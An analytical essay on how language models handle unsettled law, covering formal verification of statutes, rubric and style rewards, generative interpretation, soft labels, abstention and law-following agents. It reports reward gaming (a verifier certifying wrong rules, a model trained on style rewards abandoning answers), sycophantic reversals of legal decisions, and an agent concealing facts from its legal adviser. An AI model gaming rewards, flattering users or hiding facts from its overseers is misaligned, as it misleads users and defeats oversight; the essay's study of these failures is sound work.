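*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes having a language model translate statutes and precedents into a formal language, and having a small separate program, the kernel, check the translation for errors of logic. The design copies systems that write mathematical proofs, in which a model suggests steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. The kernel's result would also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so no court or human rater would have to score the model's work.

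The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes. Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, and Catala's basic expression has the same shape:

(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *j* := *c*)

Here *c* is the result under the general rule, *j* is the condition for applying that rule, and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the exceptions. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns *c* when *j* is true and reports "empty" when *j* is false.

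Suppose a town taxes dogs. The owner of a pet dog pays €60 a year, but owners over 70 pay €20, and owners of guide dogs pay nothing. The condition *j* is that the dog is a pet, *c* is €60, and the rules on age and guide dogs are the exceptions.

| Owner and dog | Exceptions that apply | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, poodle | None | True | €60 |
| Aged 75, poodle | Age | True | €20 |
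| Aged 75, guide dog | Age and guide dog | Not reached | Conflict |
| Aged 40, sheepdog on a farm | None | False | Empty |

Heydari and Leowald read a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap. Both are useful warnings, but neither proves that the law is indeterminate. The 75-year-old with the guide dog owes €20 or nothing, but not €60, so the wording alone is underdeterminate. A court might well settle the matter by asking what the exemption was for, since a town that exempts people who need a guide dog is unlikely to want to charge them once they turn 71. On Joseph Raz's view, the farmer's case would not be a gap, because no legal source imposes the tax on him.

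The program also does not detect doubt about what a word means. A sheepdog that sleeps on the sofa may or may not be "kept as a pet", and somebody has to enter yes or no before the program runs. The program then returns a definite result without warning that the input was in doubt.

### Bound and open questions

Heydari and Leowald therefore promise the most for what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, which leave no room for competing interpretations. For these, the kernel guarantees that the result follows from the formal rules. Under German law, for example, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a Sunday. The kernel can also prove general facts about a program, such as that a tax can never be negative. A solver searches for an input that would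 make the tax negative, and the proof succeeds if the solver establishes that none exists.

For open-textured questions, the kernel checks only the structure of the argument. The US Congress may regulate activity that substantially affects commerce between states, and Heydari and Leowald list five factors for deciding whether an activity does, such as whether it is economic. The kernel would check that the model addressed all five in the right order. The model would have to decide whether, say, growing marijuana at home for personal use is economic activity, and an answer that got every factor wrong could still pass.

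For bound determinations, such a program could label the clear cases that court records lack. For example, a program that encoded the thirty-day limit for returning a deposit could label a million invented cases in an afternoon.

### How precedents narrow the open part

Heydari and Leowald expect courts to be bound in more cases over time. They draw on John Horty's model of precedent, developed from an idea of Grant Lamond's, in which a decision ranks the reasons that competed in the case. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation. The same reasons apply to an equally fast motorised scooter, so the court must call it a vehicle too. It cannot call a child's tricycle a vehicle, because nothing about a tricycle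 supports the ban. If an ambulance enters the park, the emergency is a reason no court has weighed, so the judge may decide either way, and the decision extends the ranking for later cases.

It is plausible that fewer cases remain open as precedents accumulate for situations that recur, but new inventions keep bringing new reasons. Somebody also has to decide which reason the moped case rested on, and Llewellyn showed that lawyers accept both strict and loose readings of a precedent.

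A higher court can also undo the ranking. Heydari and Leowald mention a federal appeals court that held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel". When a similar question arose about a dredge, the court treated its earlier ruling as settling the matter. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel. A program that encoded the appeals court's earlier ruling would have certified the answer that the Supreme Court then rejected.

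### Who checks the translation?

The kernel can't check whether the program matches the law. If the model translates "over 70" as "70 or over", the logic is flawless but every 70-year-old pays too little. The dog tax contains a less obvious mistake. Because the exceptions apply whether or not the general condition is true, the program charges a 75-year-old farmer €20 for a sheepdog but finds no tax for a 40-year-old farmer. The town surely meant to give older people a discount, but the kernel would report neither a conflict nor a gap for the older farmer.

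Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap. They would narrow it by testing programs on worked examples from legal commentaries, generating large numbers of test inputs automatically, and setting the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them paragraph by paragraph. Such work can expose mistakes that people have missed. Catala helped reveal a bug in the software that France's family benefits agency used to calculate payments. But all these checks depend on a lawyer's reading of the statute. Even when the inputs are generated automatically, somebody has to say what the right output is.

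For the same reason, the reward is easier to game than Heydari and Leowald suggest when they argue that a model can't earn a reward for anything the verifier cannot certify. The verifier certifies any program that passes the logical checks and the tests, so a model can get the full reward for a wrong rule if the tests miss the error.

Their own example shows how a contestable reading can get into the code. In their version of the commerce test, a law fails if the activity it regulates is not economic, regardless of the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against counting the combined effects of non-economic activity.

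Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with other systems. They cite research in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and produced syntactically valid code 88.8% of the time. A computer can parse syntactically valid code even if the code misstates the law.

### Marking the reasoning

A rubric is a marking scheme that lists what a good answer should contain. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases. Each rubric arranges the issues in a case as a tree. For example, when a family claims on an accident policy after a death, the top issue is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident, and that depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. An answer can earn five points for the correct final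 order, two for covering the issues and three for resolving them as the court did.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it according to the whole rubric, its average score on new cases rose from 4.02 to 4.77 out of ten. When they rewarded it for the final order alone, its score rose only to 4.31. We would expect some advantage from training on the same marking scheme that the test uses. More surprisingly, the model trained on the rubric also got more final orders right than the one trained on final orders alone. They ran each kind of training only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

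This result contrasts with the study of freedom of expression cases, which found that better legal reasoning did not lead to better predictions. But that study changed the model's instructions, while Lee and colleagues changed how they trained theirs.

Training on the rubric made the model cover fewer issues. Lee and colleagues think it learned to discuss the straightforward issues and leave out the subtler ones. This would be a problem in a system that should identify where the law is unsettled.

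These rubrics still depend on courts, because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted them from the judgments. If a judge relied on an old copy of a statute, the rubric would reward the same mistake. Lee and colleagues also took the facts from the judgments, so the facts may hint at the result. They left out cases in which judges have discretion, such as claims for damages, so their results come from the part of the law where a single answer is most likely.

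Lawyers could write rubrics without a court judgment to work from, but they might not agree on them. Two groups of Korean lawyers agreed closely when they marked the same 44 answers with Lee and colleagues' rubrics (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they only had to decide whether each answer matched what the court had said.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) showed two law graduates pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and asked which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected by chance.

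### Rewards for sounding like a lawyer

Marking legal substance is expensive, so developers may be tempted to reward features that a program can count. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested the effect of doing this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%.

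After training, only 11% of the model's replies contained a properly formatted answer, down from 90% before. The replies had grown to the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens before reaching one. The answers it did give were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but there were only about 35 of them.

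They also checked the citations in a separate set of the trained model's replies. Every case name they extracted passed an automatic plausibility test, but somebody would have to look up each case in a database to find out whether it was real.

To demonstrate a failure, Sahoo and Shenk left correctness out of the reward, which no sensible developer would do. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested a more realistic reward. They always rewarded the right answer and added rewards for things like citation format and legal style one at a time, dropping each when it stopped improving results on a separate set of cases. Supervised training had already raised Qwen3-8B's average score on one benchmark from 0.641 to 0.767, and training with these rewards raised it only to 0.779. The right answers in the training data came from judicial documents, so courts still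 determined what counted as correct.

### Asking a model what the words mean

Some scholars, lawyers and judges would consult a language model directly about a disputed text. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman call this generative interpretation. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein describe the main proposals and argue against them.

The best-known judge to ask a language model what words mean is Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In a 2024 case, an insurance policy covered "landscaping", and one question was whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, and the answer was that it could. He argued that models are trained on such a wide range of writing that they can help show how ordinary people use words. He also thought the method fairly transparent, because a judge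 can publish the question and the full answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Arbel and Hoffman, who present the method as a tool for judges rather than a replacement for them, add that it is cheap, which matters when courts and litigants have little money.

Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. The answer depended on how the model had happened to phrase its definition of landscaping. If its list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times more likely to count the trampoline as landscaping than to exclude it.

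They also repeated one of Arbel and Hoffman's tests, about a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman's model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. A later model from the same company favoured the first by more than 2 to 1, but favoured the second by 5 to 1 when its sentence began "the date of the".

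Larger studies have found the same weakness. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jonathan Choi reworded each of five questions from Arbel and Hoffman 2,000 times and found that the wording affected the answers considerably. For their own study, Purushothama and colleagues put 138 insurance questions, each in nine wordings, to 15 models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a question produced the same answer under every wording.

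That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Many of them were small, and one wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was *not* covered, which would confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 questions.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. With the best wording and a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one question, a sculptor's paint-filled bathtub cracked and leaked through the floor. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

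### Newer models and better advocates

Suttle and Lillis tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 cases that had divided appeals judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They took this approach from Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who had found that models' answers to such cases were unstable. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. The same models or others then acted as judges, reading the facts and one argument from each side before naming a winner.

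Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so it should have won half of its cases if the quality of its arguments made no difference. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its cases against the weakest, depending on which of 20 judge set-ups decided them. It won 66% to 79% when the judge was GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. A label that depends on who wrote the brief is a poor record of what the law requires, although some influence is healthy because a good judge should respond to good arguments.

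In a further test, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro (which had replaced the earlier version), 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% for a version of the small model GPT-5-nano. They conclude that order had a substantial effect on almost every model, because the models were more consistent when given no arguments.

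Ordinary randomness may be enough to explain the changes for some models. Without arguments, Gemini gave its most common answer to a case up to 92% of the time. Two runs of a model like that could disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so a rate of 11% is no evidence that order mattered. The evidence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its most common answer at least 95% of the time. Randomness of that size would explain a rate of less than 10%.

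More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reversed a decision when it was reminded of it and shown an argument for the losing side. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case without any arguments, and then showed it the opposing argument. Claude changed 11% to 18% of its decisions without the reminder and 55% to 66% with it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never changed more than 19% in either version. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

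Newer models have replaced all of these and may well be more consistent. GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case suggests that models can be very consistent when the doctrine is clear. But a consistent reading can still be wrong, like the decisions of Fischman's two imaginary judges who always agreed.

### What would a model's reading prove?

Grimmelmann and colleagues have a second objection, which would remain even if models became perfectly consistent. Nobody has shown that the method measures what it is supposed to, a problem they call the epistemic gap. A large, careful survey of cereal buyers could establish what they believe about the temperature of the sun, but it couldn't establish the temperature itself. Similarly, the 95% probability a model gives the word "second" is an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in a particular sentence. It doesn't follow that 95%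 of English speakers would read the contract that way.

Defenders can reply that judges need some method, and that dictionaries and judges' own intuitions have problems too. This is a reasonable argument for using a model as a cheap aid in a small contract dispute. It is a much weaker argument for treating the model's answers as ground truth, because defenders have often checked those answers against the judges the model would replace. Newsom was reassured when ChatGPT's answer matched his own impression. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and reported that it consistently decided them correctly, by which he meant that it reached the Court's result.

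Researchers can check a model's reading without a court by comparing it with the public's answers to a survey, as they did with the insurance questions. But a survey can establish only what people take the words to mean, and *Riggs v. Palmer* showed that this doesn't settle every case.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, add the political objection that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement and that crowdsourcing its meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. This seems too strong for a statute whose drafters chose ordinary words and expected people to read them in the ordinary way. It is more persuasive when the statute uses "reasonable" or "fair", because the legislature has then left a value judgement to judges or juries. A model that makes that judgement from patterns in its training data has no comparable authority.

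## What should a system learn where the law is unsettled?

Courts, programs and language models can all produce an answer to an unsettled legal question, but none of them can show that the law required it. In deciding what a model should learn from such questions, developers can still record the court's answer, or they can record how far the judges disagreed. They can also train the model to decline to answer, which matters most when a system must act before any court has ruled.

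### What a 4–3 vote teaches

Suppose seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights find a violation by four votes to three. A hard label records "violation", while a soft label records 4/7, or about 0.57. Developers often score forecasts with log loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to what the label records. If the model gives a violation the probability *p* and the label is *q*, then

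loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

For the hard label, *q* is 1. Training pushes the loss down, so lower is better.

| Model's forecast of a violation | Loss against "violation" | Loss against 4/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

When a court splits 4–3, a model trained on the hard label scores best by giving the winning side a probability close to 1, even though one vote would have reversed the result. With the soft label, the best forecast is 4/7.

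A model trained on hard labels can still learn to express uncertainty. If the training data contain 100 cases that look alike to the model, and the court found a violation in 57 of them, the best forecast for each is a 0.57 probability of a violation. But close cases are often unusual, and a large model can memorise the one label it gets for each. Soft labels should help for such cases, although they barely improved LegalBERT's match with the judges' votes.

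A vote share is also a poor forecast of the result. If four-sevenths (57%) of a large pool of judges would find a violation, and seven of them sit and vote independently, a majority will find one about 65% of the time. Seven votes are also too few to estimate the pool's share precisely. By the usual statistical test, a 4–3 vote is compatible with a pool in which anywhere from 18% to 90% of judges would find a violation.

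The share may therefore depend largely on which judges sat. It also doesn't show why they disagreed. Four judges may have been sure of a violation and three equally sure there was none, or all seven may have found the case close. They may have agreed about the law and disagreed about whether to believe the prisoner. On Dworkin's view, 4/7 is at best a degree of confidence in an answer that already exists. On Hart's view, if the law left the question open, the correct label was "open", and the fraction adds no information about the law.

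A developer could get a better measure by giving the same file to a large, politically mixed group of lawyers and asking each how sure they were and whether their doubts concerned the facts or the law. That would be expensive, but it would separate kinds of disagreement that a vote share combines.

### One reading presented as fact

Even a model that has learned from judges who disagree may give its user a single answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model returning one of a term's several legitimate readings as if it were the only one. An Iowa school district, for example, used ChatGPT to look for library books that state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides that.

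Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider Judge Newsom's question about whether "landscaping" includes installing a trampoline. Most critics of using language models this way doubt that a model can reliably find the right answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there was one right answer. A judge who chooses between readings normally has to give reasons, which lawyers can attack on appeal, whereas a model that simply answers "yes" makes the same choice look like a fact about English.

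Models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, as people do all the time. How much harm this does depends on what the user needed to know. Someone who asks whether an expense is "necessary" under tax law may act on the answer and learn only later that courts disagree about what the word means.

### Do models notice disagreement?

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* offers some evidence that models can turn a flexible standard into a rule. It put 25 questions about quantities to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people were asked for a legally reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. On most questions, the models' answers clustered more tightly than people's. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering for repairs. Most answered that a city could charge $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while half of the people gave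 an amount at least $75 away from the median human answer.

The models, all from 2024 or 2025, gave a median answer of 90 days for how long the government could detain an immigrant before deportation, while the median for people was ten days. The researchers treat this as a sign of a possible lean towards the government. But US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing somebody after a final order, and California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. The models may have been recalling these rules, in which case their mistake was to apply one state's rule to a question that named no state. They also could not hedge, because they were instructed to give a number without any reasoning.

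More recent models did register disagreement when they were allowed to answer "hard to say". *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the majority opinion and the dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it followed the text of the law or its purpose, and could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators agreed about 69% of the time. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered the same questions. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed.

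The last part of that result is less impressive than it looks. There were only three possible answers, so whenever the three annotators all differed, one of them must have chosen "hard to say", and a model that also chose it was agreeing with that annotator. The annotators were also interpreting the philosophy in an opinion, not deciding what the law required.

The models had to answer yes or no to the legal question in each case. Without any information about the judge, they gave the Court's answer 91% of the time, although the justices had split in every case. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the decisions. The researchers then gave the models an anonymous profile of a judge's legal philosophy, built from earlier opinions. The models then predicted dissenters' answers correctly 41% of the time, up from 9%, but their accuracy for the majority fell from 91% to 83%.

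So the models could often produce the losing side's answer when given a reason to. As a rough test of whether a legal question is unsettled, a developer might ask it with several judicial profiles and see whether the answer changes. The developer would need to check the results against lawyers' opinions, since a model may change its answer merely because the prompt changed.

### When should a model decline to answer?

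Developers can also train a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer. Suppose the model gets one point for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so the model should answer above that level and abstain below it. A heavier penalty for mistakes raises the threshold. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise suggest adjusting rewards so that hedging sometimes scores higher than a decisive answer.

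It is hard to decide which answers were right. If the labels come from courts, the model learns to abstain only when it can't predict the court, so it would confidently answer a question that always splits the justices six to three. To teach it about unsettled law, developers would have to collect lawyers' answers and reward the model for abstaining when the lawyers disagree.

Abstaining also leaves some users without help, which an accuracy score may not show. A model that gets 98% of 800 settled questions and 55% of 200 unsettled ones right scores 89.4% overall. If it abstains on exactly the unsettled questions, its score rises to 98%, but one user in five gets no answer. Unlike a company, a tenant arguing over a $500 deposit probably can't pay a lawyer instead.

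Declining to answer is most useful when somebody else can supply what the model lacks, such as a missing fact or knowledge of local practice. If the law itself is open, a lawyer may not know the answer either, and the user would be better served by a short account of both readings and the risk of relying on each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing alternative readings side by side. They also describe a content-moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case and sends it to a person if the verdicts conflict. This works only if the model's answers are fairly stable. The models that Purushothama and colleagues tested on insurance contracts changed their answers so easily that such a system would have sent almost every question to a person.

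### Interpretive canons for AI principles

AI companies face the same problem in the principles they write for their own models. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 principles from the ones Anthropic wrote for Claude. They asked five open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. On 20 of the principles, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. On the principle that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in more than 85%.

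As with split decisions on the Supreme Court, a conversation counts as split if even one of the five models dissents. If 85% of conversations are split, two randomly chosen models would disagree on about 34% of all conversations if every split were 4–1, and about 51% if every split were 3–2. That is still a lot of disagreement for a principle meant to guide training.

He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, and tried 12 methods based on legal practice, such as reading a principle narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tested these on the five most disputed principles and 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous verdict, 0.50 for a 4–1 split and 0.67 for 3–2. Disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, when the models had no method to follow. Many of the methods reduced disagreement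 about a principle on making few assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit. Rewriting ambiguous principles also made verdicts more consistent.

But the choice of method can decide the result. Narrow and broad readings sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same reply, as Llewellyn's opposed canons did in the greyhound example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that people can reasonably disagree about what benefits humanity, and that making the models agree would only hide that disagreement. The objection is persuasive for the principle about benefiting humanity but much less so for the one about assumptions, where a little more detail might satisfy everyone.

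A company can clarify its own rules because it wrote them. Someone labelling cases under a town's ordinance has no authority to clarify the ordinance. If the developer instructs every annotator to read "other animals" narrowly, the labels will agree, but the developer, rather than the council or a court, will have decided the greyhound case.

### Acting when the law is doubtful

An AI agent that carries out tasks can't always wait for better labels. In *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022), Cullen O'Keefe proposed a procedure for an agent considering an action that would benefit the person it works for:

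1. If the action is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't take it.
2. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information to a legal adviser, called the Counselor, who estimates the expected legal consequences. The agent weighs these against the benefit and decides.
3. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.

The Counselor could be a human lawyer or another AI system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the wider idea for agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts can.

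The procedure requires a model to sort conduct into three groups, so training it only on "violation" and "no violation" would leave out the third group, where it needs advice. O'Keefe lists recognising legal uncertainty as an unsolved problem and adds that training must not reward an agent for staying ignorant of the law. An agent might also hide facts from the Counselor to get a favourable opinion. If the Counselor is a language model, a well-written argument for one side may sway it.

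Suppose an agent manages flats, and a departing tenant has left forty nail holes that will cost $600 to repair. The landlord may deduct the cost of damage from the deposit, but not the cost of ordinary wear, and no court has ruled on nail holes. A landlord who deducts unlawfully must repay the $600 and pay a $600 penalty. The Counselor puts the chance that the deduction is unlawful at 40%. On average, deducting is then worth

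600 − 0.4 × 1,200 = $120

to the landlord, so the agent may deduct. Holmes's bad man would also consider that perhaps one tenant in ten sues, which raises the value to $552. O'Keefe excludes this reasoning, because the Counselor has to imagine a fair hearing in which everyone knows the relevant facts. If the chance of illegality were 60%, O'Keefe's agent would return the money and the bad man would still keep it.

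This example partly supports Boeglin's argument that a system guiding its own conduct needs less from the law than a judge resolving other people's disputes. A judge has to decide whether nail holes are damage, but the agent can avoid the question by returning the whole deposit, which is clearly lawful, or by asking the landlord to offer a compromise.

But the landlord pays for that caution and may switch to a bolder agent. If the agent deducts the money, that may settle the dispute in practice, because a tenant who can't afford to sue has to accept its reading of the law. An agent that manages 100,000 flats would apply that reading to far more tenancies than any court will rule on. Boeglin also suggests that AI systems could concentrate on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that authorities regularly enforce. Such a system would give little protection to tenants with small claims.

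Boeglin's argument holds only where there is a clearly lawful alternative whose drawbacks aren't too great, and sometimes no option is clearly lawful. For example, an agent might handle messages for a therapist in a US state that requires therapists to warn the victims of serious threats but otherwise forbids them to reveal what patients say. One evening a patient writes that his brother "will be sorry tomorrow". Warning the brother may breach confidentiality, and silence may breach the duty to warn. If the agent can't reach the therapist or the clinic's lawyer, it has to decide, as a judge would, but in much less time.

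The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* count law's established ways of resolving disagreement about its meaning as an advantage over morality, but these mostly work only after somebody has acted. Exceptions include the written rulings that the US tax authority gives, for a fee, to taxpayers who ask about a planned transaction. If the transaction can wait a few months, an AI agent could suggest applying for a ruling, and would then have an official answer before acting.

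### Could prediction complete the law?

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie expect unsettled law largely to disappear. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), they predict that law will reach "functional completeness", in which practically any legal question has an instant and just answer. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) sets out their argument in order to reject it. Aidid and Alarie consider uncertainty a major source of injustice because it favours people who can afford lawyers. As evidence that computers can remove it, they point to models that predict with over 90% accuracy how US courts will apply the economic substance doctrine, which targets transactions with no real purpose except to save tax.

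Markou accepts that legal advice is too expensive and courts too slow, but doubts that prediction is the remedy. He and Simon Deakin argued earlier that machine learning can imitate the way appeals correct errors, but not the way courts extend old concepts to new facts and sometimes break with precedent. He also cites Reuben Binns's point that a single new precedent can overrule the old ones in every similar case, while a single new training example hardly changes a model. This is a good objection to a model that only extrapolates from past outcomes, but a weaker one to a language model that reads the new precedent before answering.

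A more serious problem arises if judges follow the forecasts. Suppose 60% of judges would decide an open question for the taxpayer, so a model predicts that taxpayers will win. If half of the judges adopt the prediction and the rest decide as before, taxpayers win 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). The model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has found a better legal argument. A developer who retrained the model on the new decisions would see stronger evidence for the same answer. If every judge followed the model, it would always be right, and the law would be settled for the taxpayer only because 60% of judges initially leaned that way.

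Precedent can also fix an early answer, but the court that sets it must publish its reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Judges can rule narrowly to leave a question open. A forecast allows for none of these things unless someone builds them in. Markou adds that discretion would move to the people who choose the training data and the thresholds.

A legislature could make the law complete at once by declaring the model's answer final and correct. The model would then be the scorer in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, and could never be wrong.

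### Clear law can be unjust

Aidid and Alarie expect law to become more just as it becomes more certain. For some people it would. For example, a tenant who knows exactly what the landlord may deduct from the deposit is harder to cheat. But certainty doesn't guarantee justice, because lawyers can agree completely about what an unjust law requires.

In 1958 Richard and Mildred Loving, a white man and a black woman, married in Washington, DC, and went home to Virginia, which banned marriages between white people and people of other races. They pleaded guilty the next year. Virginia's highest court had upheld the ban in 1955, so any competent lawyer would have labelled their conduct a violation. Measuring disagreement among lawyers would have revealed no problem with that label, yet the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1967.

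Boeglin responds to the objection that law is flawed by arguing that people should reform bad laws for everyone, not give AI a separate set of rules. Even so, he worries about AI absorbing the values of countries that discriminate. His argument is strong against a company that wants to replace an ordinary statute with its own preferences, but weak for Virginia in 1958, where a poll tax helped keep many black citizens from voting on the laws that governed them.

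Under O'Keefe's procedure, an agent asked to arrange the Lovings' trip would have refused, because Virginia also made it a crime for interracial couples to marry elsewhere and return. Yet their case reached the Supreme Court because they broke the law. An agent that helped people break any law it classified as unjust would raise the opposite danger, because its developer's views would override the legislature's.

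Developers can avoid part of this conflict by separating what the law requires from what the system should do. The law permits many acts without requiring them, so an agent could often lawfully refuse to help enforce a bad law. Where the law leaves a choice, Boeglin suggests that an agent could follow its user's ethical views or ask a person. Changing the legal label would be a mistake. If annotators had marked the Lovings' marriage "no violation" out of sympathy, a model trained on their labels would have given other couples false assurance that they were safe from arrest.
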